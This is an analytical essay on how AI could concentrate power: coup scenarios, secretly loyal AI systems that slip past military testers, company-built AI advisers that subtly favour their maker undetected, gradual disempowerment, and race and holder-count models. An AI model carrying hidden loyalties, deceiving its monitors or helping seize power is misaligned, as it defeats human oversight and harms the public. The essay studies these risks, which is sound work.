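4. The president orders the machines to surround the legislature. The remaining human units could fight back. To keep them in barracks, the president could use hacked military communications to convince each unit that the others have already joined.
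5. The president holds on to power. Strikes and civil disobedience bring down many new regimes, but they lose much of their force if AI workers can keep the power stations and tax offices running. The president could eventually replace the human allies who helped with the coup as well.

The second step matters most. Current military AI follows instructions, and a human operator is responsible for checking that they are legal. If the operator is removed, that check happens only if the machine makes it. A machine that could not be used for a coup would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was lawful, and armies have good reasons not to want weapons that refuse orders. The other steps are mostly familiar from past coups, but AI makes them easier.

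Some AI executives also worry about governments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could", in an exchange reproduced in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He said he would prefer some form of joint oversight by several elected governments. He could be right about governments even though he has an obvious interest in not handing over his company.

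### A company leader's route

A chief executive has no legal claim to command an army, but controls how the AI is made. In Forethought's main scenario for a company, the executive starts by replacing engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. Some employees ask for stricter ethical limits, but managers answer that these would slow the work. The executive then tells the AI engineers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him or her. This may be legal, in which case AI engineers that refuse only illegal instructions would do it.

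Next, the compromised systems have to get past military testers and into the armed forces. The testers would have a reasonable chance of stopping them if several companies with equally good AI could examine one another's products, but a much poorer chance if only the company that built the systems could inspect them. Finally, the executive gives the order and faces whatever forces still rely on other software or on people.

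Forethought also describes a cruder version. A company automates its own research, then other kinds of work, and uses the profits to build factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build a fleet of small drones and seizes the capital. Raising a private army today would take thousands of people and several years, and the authorities would notice long before it was a threat. The scenario works only if machines can do nearly all of the work quickly enough that officials react too late.

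*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a company might get that far ahead. Cotra expects people to depend more and more on AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. This is bearable while several companies sell systems of similar quality, because a government can use one company's system to check another's. But in an intelligence explosion, a company that is a few months ahead could end up with systems so much better than anyone else's that only its own AI would be good enough to monitor them.

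The army and police might have to rely on that company, and if its models obeyed the chief executive, the army and police would in effect obey the chief executive too. The company could instead sell nothing and use its systems to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Cotra calls this plausible and stresses that it depends heavily on how fast capabilities grow.

People in the industry seem to expect the leading AI company to be a few months ahead. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) describes an informal poll by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the "AI 2027" scenario. He asked about 100 people at a talk, some 40% of them from frontier AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its AI research. The typical answer was about three months, and respondents expected the company to give up only about a third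 of that lead to develop more safely.

If capability doubled every month from then on, a three-month lead would make the leader eight times as capable as its nearest rival, and a two-month lead four times. Nobody knows whether either lead would be enough to defeat an army. A show of hands is also weak evidence, though many of these people may know more than outsiders about how far apart the companies are.

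The state is the biggest obstacle to a company leader taking control of a country. Governments can already cut off a product within days. Gunitsky notes that in June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everybody until officials lifted the order at the end of the month. A reader of Cotra's post replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation would stop the chief executive, but it would also give the head of government exclusive access to the AI, making it easier for that leader to seize power.

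Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which raised its own army, collected taxes and ruled much of India. But the company conquered territory far from London under a British charter. It never overpowered the British state, and in 1858 Parliament took its territories away. An AI company might likewise be more dangerous to a country with no leverage over it than to the country that hosts its data centres.

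### Power without a coup

Most of these scenarios require someone to give an illegal order, but power could also become concentrated without one. 80,000 Hours points out that today no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%, so nobody is close to being able to make all the important decisions. Its profile of the problem, by Hadshar, describes an economic and an informational way someone could gain that much power.

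Governments look after their people partly for moral and electoral reasons, and partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would lose that economic incentive. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which rulers who live off oil or minerals answer less to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and it stayed one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from, although the Norwegian state still needed Norwegians to run it.

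The informational route depends on people getting their news and advice from AI systems. If a few companies control those systems, they can influence what voters believe and what officials recommend. They can also make it harder for people to notice that they are losing power or to organise against it.

Hadshar illustrates both with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI learns to do research as well as human scientists. Rivals, including some in China, are only months behind, so the American government merges all AI development into a secret project under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

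By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power used for American AI, but drops the idea because the council's economic models predict that blocking it would ruin the economy and let China pull ahead. The council's advisers all run on Apex technology and subtly favour Apex, in ways that weaker models can't detect. By 2035, Apex's executives and their partners have no need to take over openly, though they could.

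In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a scenario in which a few oligarchs gain power without force. Elections continue as before, and candidates compete to offer the nicest material benefits, but the oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Voters are getting richer, so they go along with it, and for a long time almost nobody has a reason to resist.

The story also depends on unlikely carelessness by the government. A government that feared foreign spies would have a strong reason not to buy all its advisers from a single company, and Apex's rivals would have every reason to point out the risk. A company seems more likely to gain a lot of influence over policy this way than to end up controlling everything. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes the more modest claim that AI agents could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over the state.

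People could lose power even if nobody set out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they needed people to take part. In its scenario, companies and governments replace workers because machines are cheaper, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. Companies then use their profits to lobby for policies that speed this up. The result might be institutions that no longer respond to people, even without a dictator or oligarchs, and rules against coups would not prevent it.

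### Engineers, police and slow institutions

Gunitsky's main objection is that a dictator who automates the state still depends on people, though fewer of them. Someone has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge whether they are doing it properly. Gunitsky compares these engineers to the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors and sometimes removed them. During a mutiny, for example, the engineers could delay the systems' warnings by a few hours.

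Russia already makes concessions to keep its technology workers. When they began leaving in 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and it later exempted them from mobilisation for the war in Ukraine. Many autocracies would also have to rent their AI from foreign companies, which could switch it off.

Forethought's scenarios assume that AI can maintain and improve itself, so this objection is strongest before AI can do that. Gunitsky expects AI to need human staff for the foreseeable future, though one prominent researcher he spoke to was convinced that it soon won't. If that researcher is right, the engineers are a temporary check, but still a useful one, because a ruler has to overcome any resistance from them before he can do without other people.

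Another objection, from Lian (2026) in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, is that surveillance tells a ruler whom to arrest, but police officers still have to make the arrests, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* adds that any system for predicting who will cause trouble has to trade false alarms against missed threats.

Catching most plotters can mean flagging far more innocent people, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 of a country's 100 million adults are plotting against the government. A system that catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would identify 9,000 plotters and about a million innocent people. Arresting them all would make many new enemies. Tightening the system to flag only one innocent person in 10,000 would cut the false alarms to about 10,000, but would also miss more plotters.

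Both objections concern surveillance that relies on human police. They would matter much less to a ruler with robots to make the arrests, although the false alarms would remain.

Governments also adopt new technology slowly. Armies take years to buy equipment and change how they train, and an army that still consists mostly of people can refuse an illegal order. This should delay any takeover that relies on robots in the army or AI in the ministries, but not one that relies on exclusive access, because a company can use its own models as soon as it finishes training them.

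The same slowness affects the institutions that are supposed to prevent a takeover. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and may not carry over to AI. A court that takes a year to hear a case can check a president who needs several years to build up power, but it would be much less effective if AI workers cut that time to a month.

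Short leads between AI companies are probably the best reason for optimism. If several companies stay within weeks of each other and sell what they build, no chief executive has exclusive access to anything important for long, and officials can use one company's model to test another's. But this would not protect against a president who demands loyal robots, since all of the companies might be willing to supply them.

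### How likely experts think it is

Scenarios like these can show how a takeover might happen and who could prevent it, but not how likely it is. A detailed story can make a series of unlikely events feel probable. If each of the president's five steps had an even chance of success and the steps were independent, the plan would work about 3% of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because a president with obedient robots will find judges easier to deal with. If success in the first two steps raised the chance of each later step to 80%, the plan would work about 13% of the time. Both figures are for a president who attempts the plan, which most presidents would never do.

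*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post by nonplus for Forethought's newsletter, gives a probability for each of the main routes. Overall, it estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of both assumptions holding would therefore put the chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control at about 14%.

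Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can notice it becoming too powerful and stop it. That figure somewhat understates the danger from companies, since it leaves out the route in which a company works with a head of government.

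The post describes these figures as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model that runs on more detailed gut estimates, and it gives wide ranges. Such a model can keep someone's guesses consistent, but it can't make up for a lack of evidence. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that people should carefully examine the pathways and assumptions behind precise-looking claims about catastrophic risk. The post provides its pathways and assumptions, which are more useful than the total. A reader who thinks 23% is far too high can still agree that heads of government are a bigger danger than company leaders. If they are, putting a single government in charge of AI would reduce the smaller risk and could increase the larger one.

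*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by thezvi, reports that the interviewer summed up the view of Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Christiano is mainly worried about AI systems that nobody controls, but a system able to overthrow a government by itself could presumably also do it for an owner who controlled it.

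Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited a much larger group, 272 experts from 37 countries, for the Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 kinds of risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming no new precautions and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.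 The table compares the category closest to catastrophic misuse with the one closest to power concentration.

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with pragmatic precautions | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who named it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

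*The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the experts' average.*

The experts rated misuse slightly higher on every measure, but the differences are small, and the two confidence intervals overlap for about three-quarters of their width. The study therefore gives no good reason to treat either danger as clearly worse, and it is evidence against policies that address only one.

The categories are also broader than the dangers they stand for here. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who expected a few companies to get enormously rich could rate it highly without expecting any coups. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes weapons that governments build as well as attacks by criminals and terrorists. The scale also groups disasters of very different severity together as catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent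 authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million at which catastrophe begins. If so, power centralisation could do far more expected harm than weapons and cyberattacks even if both had the same probability of catastrophe.

The percentages are probably too high. Many of the experts specialise in AI risk, some volunteered, and they rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Some of those tournaments counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people, so their figures are hard to compare with the experts'. On the other hand, the experts gave their answers in 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then.

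The experts also weren't asked about particular precautions. They expected pragmatic ones to reduce both dangers, but each may have had different measures in mind. An expert thinking of better defences against hacking could reasonably expect both dangers to fall. But if the measure was a rule that only a few approved organisations may hold the most capable models, the expert would have had to decide whether it made misuse less likely while also making a takeover easier.

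## Models of races and of how many should hold a dangerous capability

Formal models can put the dangers of misuse and of concentrated power into one calculation. They show how the safest number of holders of a dangerous capability depends on the models' inputs, but they can't show how likely either danger is, because nobody has measured those inputs. The number of holders also affects the risk of accidents, since developers competing to be first may neglect safety.

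### Why competing teams take risks

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a random level of skill, with every value between 0 and *µ* equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
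4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *µ* is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point in a race where skills differ by up to ten points. If *µ* is 0.1, dropping every precaution outweighs any difference in skill.

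In the model, teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

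If teams know their own skill but not their rivals', a team with skill *x* chooses *s* = *x*/*k*, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. If everyone's skill is public, only the leader's margin over the second team, *Δ*, matters. The leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, the highest level of safety at which the second team wouldn't want to cut its own precautions enough to overtake. In both cases *s* can't exceed 1. The chance of disaster is then:

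| What teams know | Chance of disaster | If skill matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) | 0 once *µ* reaches *en* |
| Only their own | 1 − *nµ*/[(*n* + 1)*k*] | *k*^*n*/[(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*] once *µ* reaches *k* |
| Everyone's | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | Add (*µ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*] once *µ* reaches *e* |

These are the results when *µ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's skill | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
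|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because only unskilled teams then take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

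Teams that know more about each other's skill also tend to take more risks, because they can see when the race is close. When skill matters little and enmity is low, however, making every team's skill public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Making it public is never safer than having no team know any team's skill, including its own.

A team that expects its rival to use AI to seize power will have high enmity toward it, so fear of concentrated power can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. But merging would leave fewer rivals to check the winner, a drawback their model doesn't include.

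### Races in which rivals can respond

In that model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The level of capability that society can safely handle rises at a steady rate *g*, on a scale where a firm's top speed is 1. Whenever the leading firm is above that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate *β* with its rival's.

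In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time, *λ*, is the same however far above the safe level the leader is. There are three possibilities:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. That threshold is how much faster their profits grow if both race than if both stay at the safe level.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms can sustain pacing, and racing no matter what is no longer an equilibrium. That threshold is how much faster one firm's profits grow if it races, whatever its rival does.
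- If *λ* is between the two, they may do either, depending on what they expect of each other.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety improves faster, with *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms can agree to hold back when the risk is only a fifth as large. Between the two thresholds, both firms would earn more by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

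These firms care only about risks to their own profits. They would not slow down for fear of a misuse that killed many people but left the developer in business. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to hold back.

They also studied what happens when firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Otherwise a firm can secretly build a lead that its rival can't erase by racing later. The finding that ignorance makes a race safer applies when teams choose only once, because knowing that a rival is close then only tempts them to cut corners. When teams can respond to each other, a firm that knows it is being watched has less to gain by cheating. Real companies can respond, so the argument for openness about internal progress is probably stronger.

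There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In a two-player game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each company chooses every round between a safe step, which moves it forward by 1 and costs money, and an unsafe step, which moves it forward by 1.5 but raises its own risk of a setback. Whoever is ahead after a hidden number of rounds wins a prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were behind chose the unsafe step more often, and that players also responded to what their opponent had just done. These results support the idea that rivalry encourages risk-taking. But a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so the game doesn't test whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain risk-taking.

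### The unilateralist's curse

Having many holders of a capability can be dangerous even if nobody is racing. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to hunt. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but one person's decision was enough, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to illustrate a general problem. If any one of *N* people can take a harmful action, and each has an independent probability *p* of taking it, the chance that somebody does is

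*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each holder of a dangerous capability has a 1% chance of acting disastrously, the chance of disaster is about 10% with 10 holders and about 63% with 100.

Holders can do harm without being malicious. In the paper's model, everyone wants to do good but can misjudge whether an action would help. Suppose an action's true value is −1 and people's estimates vary around that with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the action is worthwhile. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

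If the five voted and obeyed the majority, the chance would fall to about 3%. Requiring everyone to agree would lower it further, but there would then be a 58% chance that at least one of the five vetoed an equally good action, one with a true value of +1. A council sharing control of AI would face the same choice between voting rules.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could discuss the evidence, vote, or follow existing laws. Someone who can't consult the others could set a higher bar for acting, since being the only one who wants to act is a sign of having overestimated the benefits. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is avoidable, because people who know they are fallible can allow for it. These measures don't restrain someone who wants to do harm.

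The paper also raises the objection to its own proposal that much progress has come from people who acted against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this objection as a reason to reject the paper's conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones. Ellsberg's case shows that people who act alone can expose those in power, so a rule that discourages them could reduce misuse but also make it easier to concentrate power.

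### How many holders would be safest

The curse alone would suggest having one holder, or none. But a holder without rivals could come to dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that this would happen the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect an intelligence explosion to turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. The leader could then develop weapons that neutralise its opponents' defences, and use force or threats to shut down every other AI programme. Supporters of what the paper calls the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many jobs but not to let one actor prevail over all others by force.

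An example with invented numbers combines both risks. Suppose that a single holder has a 30% chance of coming to dominate, that this chance falls in proportion to the number of holders, and that each holder adds a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse. With *n* holders, the total risk is roughly

0.30/*n* + 0.01*n*

| Holders | Risk of domination | Risk of misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 31% |
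| 5 | 6% | 5% | **11%** |
| 30 | 1% | 30% | 31% |

In this model, one holder and thirty holders are equally dangerous, for opposite reasons. Adding the risks together is an approximation that overstates misuse when there are many holders. For thirty holders, it gives a 30% risk of misuse, while the exact formula for the unilateralist's curse gives 26%.

If *D* is the risk that a lone holder dominates and *m* is the misuse risk that each holder adds, the best number of holders is close to the square root of *D*/*m*. In this example that is about 5.5, and five and six holders are equally good. The table shows how the answer changes with each assumption.

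| Change to the example | Best number | Total risk at that number | Total risk with five holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 or 6 | 11% | 11% |
| Each holder adds 0.1% misuse risk | 17 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Each holder adds 5% misuse risk | 2 or 3 | 25% | 31% |
| A lone holder has a 10% chance of dominating | 3 | 6.3% | 7% |
| A lone holder has a 60% chance of dominating | 8 | 15.5% | 17% |
| Domination risk falls with the square of the number | 4 | 5.9% | 6.2% |
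| Racing adds a 1% accident risk per holder | 4 | 15.5% | 16% |

Someone who thinks domination would be twice as bad as misuse can double *D*, which gives the same best number of holders as the row with a 60% chance. The best number depends heavily on the misuse risk. Someone who puts the chance that a lone holder dominates below 2% should prefer a single holder.

Choosing slightly the wrong number of holders usually raises the total risk only a little. With the original numbers, anything from four to eight holders keeps it below 12%. Reducing the underlying risks matters more. If better safeguards made each holder a tenth as likely to cause a catastrophe, the total risk with the same five holders would fall from 11% to 6.5%.

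### When knowledge helps defenders

The example treats holders only as possible attackers, but many would use the capability for defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more.

Publication helps attackers only if they can use the research and would not have obtained it otherwise. So it most helps people in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, of whom 20 could make the discovery themselves and 900 couldn't follow a paper describing it. Publishing that paper helps the other 80. If the researchers also release working code that 600 of the 900 can run, publication helps 680 people.

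Defenders benefit if they didn't already know about the danger, if a remedy exists, and if they can get it to everyone who needs it. Software flaws tend to meet these conditions. A company can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically.

Pathogens are a much worse case, because knowing how to make a virus doesn't mean anyone can make a vaccine against it. There is still no vaccine for HIV. Even a good vaccine has to reach people one at a time, and some will refuse it.

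Other cases also resemble pathogens more than software, because the weakness is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change.

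Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They also rejected the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do.

Their conclusion relied mostly on AI that imitates people. AI that finds software flaws is partly a different case, since a company can publish a flaw after the software's owner has repaired it. Publishing the model is riskier, because attackers can use it to look for unrepaired flaws.

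#### The balance can reverse as both sides invest more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when attackers and defenders both get better tools, this can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find *x* of them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, an average of *x*(1 − *x*/100).

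| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

As both sides find more flaws, attackers gain until each side finds half of them, and lose after that. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders at every stage. But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, and programmers add new code all the time. To win in the long run, defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear.

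The same pattern can appear whenever defenders can block each line of attack and eventually cover all of them. An army with only enough soldiers for half a border leaves gaps for an invader, but a larger army may be able to guard the whole border. Missile defence probably doesn't work this way. If a defender fires ten interceptors at ten missiles, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, one missile gets through on average. With 100 of each, ten get through. Defenders can't fill the sky with interceptors, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

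Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests why pathogens differ from software. A defender who finds the same software flaw as an attacker can remove it, but a defender who learns to make the same virus as an attacker can't stop the attacker from releasing it. Defenders also have no fixed list of possible viruses to work through. More research on how to make dangerous viruses might therefore never come to favour defence. Investment in vaccines and disease surveillance might eventually do so, because these can work against many viruses at once.

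The best number of holders therefore depends on the capability. It makes sense to give many defenders tools for finding software flaws, preferably before attackers get them, but to give very few people tools for designing biological viruses. One general-purpose model may be able to do both, in which case developers would need to restrict particular abilities instead of the whole model.

States can be better off when attackers have a strong advantage than when they have an intermediate one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack. They do worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because they arm heavily to prevent war and fight large wars when that fails. A strong advantage for attackers makes wars likely but shorter and smaller. This result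 depends on both sides being states with something to lose, so it is of little use for predicting what terrorists would do.

### Unequal holders, collusion, theft and AI that disobeys

A count of holders is misleading if one of them is far ahead. Suppose one of five holders has 80% of the total capability and the others have 5% each. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the shares, which gives 0.65 here, compared with 0.2 for five equal holders. Using 0.65 in place of 1/*n* in the worked example raises the risk of domination from 6% to 19.5%, and the total risk from 11% to 24.5%. Adding more small holders would barely reduce the total risk, but helping one of the four smaller holders catch up could reduce it more.

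Collusion has a similar effect. If all five holders conspired, the chance of domination would be 30%, the same as with a single holder, and misuse would still add 5%. The total of 35% is worse than with one holder or five genuine rivals. Companies that depend on the same government could end up in this position without a secret agreement, if that government can order all of them to cooperate.

Thieves could become holders without permission. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that someone who steals a model's weights is effectively in the position of its designers and can retrain it to serve their own goals. If each holder in the example also had a 2% chance that a group would steal its model and cause a catastrophe with it, the best number of holders would fall from five or six to three, with a total risk of 19%.

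But theft can also break a monopoly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the winner of an AI race might not take everything, because rivals could copy, steal or independently rediscover its capabilities. If so, the 30% estimate for a lone holder dominating may be too high. The effect of theft therefore depends on whether the likely thief is a terrorist group or a competing state. Fudenberg and Koh don't model theft, but it would presumably make a firm less eager to race for a lead that its rival could steal.

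Their model does let safety improve over time, but at a rate neither firm can change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two identical players, makes the same simplification. Its proposed extension would let players choose how much to spend on safety research, so that one could become safer than the other.

The best number of holders also rises as defences improve. If safeguards cut the misuse risk per holder from 1% to 0.1% over several years, the best number would rise from five or six to 17. A government could start with a few holders and admit others later, if the first holders allowed it.

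All of these calculations assume that AI does what its holder wants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing for superintelligence could be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of the AI, which might then become the dominant power. If each holder built a different system that could fail independently, the risk of losing control would rise with the number of holders. If each system added a 5% risk, the best number of holders in the example would fall to two, with a total risk of 27%. If every holder instead had a copy of the same model, with a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, that risk would stay at 5% however many copies there were, and the best number would stay at five or six.

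Better methods for making AI obey would reduce this risk, but they would also help some people misuse AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* explains that how much they help misusers depends on the method and on who has enough access to use it. If a model's weights are open, everyone has that access, and a method that makes an AI reliably obey its developer can also make it reliably obey a terrorist.

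## What physicists and biologists did when research looked dangerous

Models of technology races leave out how scientists behave when they think their own research is dangerous. In 1939, physicists had to decide what to do about nuclear fission. Biologists have since faced similar decisions about recombinant DNA, bird flu and mirror-image bacteria.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron made an atom release two more neutrons, and each of those did the same to another atom, the reaction would grow until it released enormous energy. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other.

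British physicists were unimpressed, and the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that they had some reason to be. Szilard's scheme depended on a nuclear process that nobody had yet observed. Chemists in Germany found such a process in December 1938, when they split uranium atoms.

By then Szilard was in New York. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming that a bomb would work and taking precautions.

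In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was the only other one doing similar experiments, to say that he might cable later to propose holding back results. He had sent no cable by March, when the French group published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their own papers to a journal. After German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the physicists agreed to delay publication.

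On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure they were harmless. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that physicists could keep one secret.

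The French refused. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his group had several practical objections too:

- They thought nuclear power was a much nearer prospect than a bomb, and needed to publish first to raise money for it.
- They didn't believe everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting.
- They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
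- An American news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already made their discovery, so they thought the secret was out.

On 22 April 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, more than enough for a chain reaction. The true figure is about 2.5. Physicists at Columbia then stopped withholding their own results and published too. This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, because one laboratory ended the secrecy by publishing even though almost every other laboratory had agreed to it.

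Weart blames the French paper for prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The paper probably brought these programmes forward, but not by much. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after hearing about fission, so a complete ban on publication would have had to stop people from drawing an obvious conclusion.

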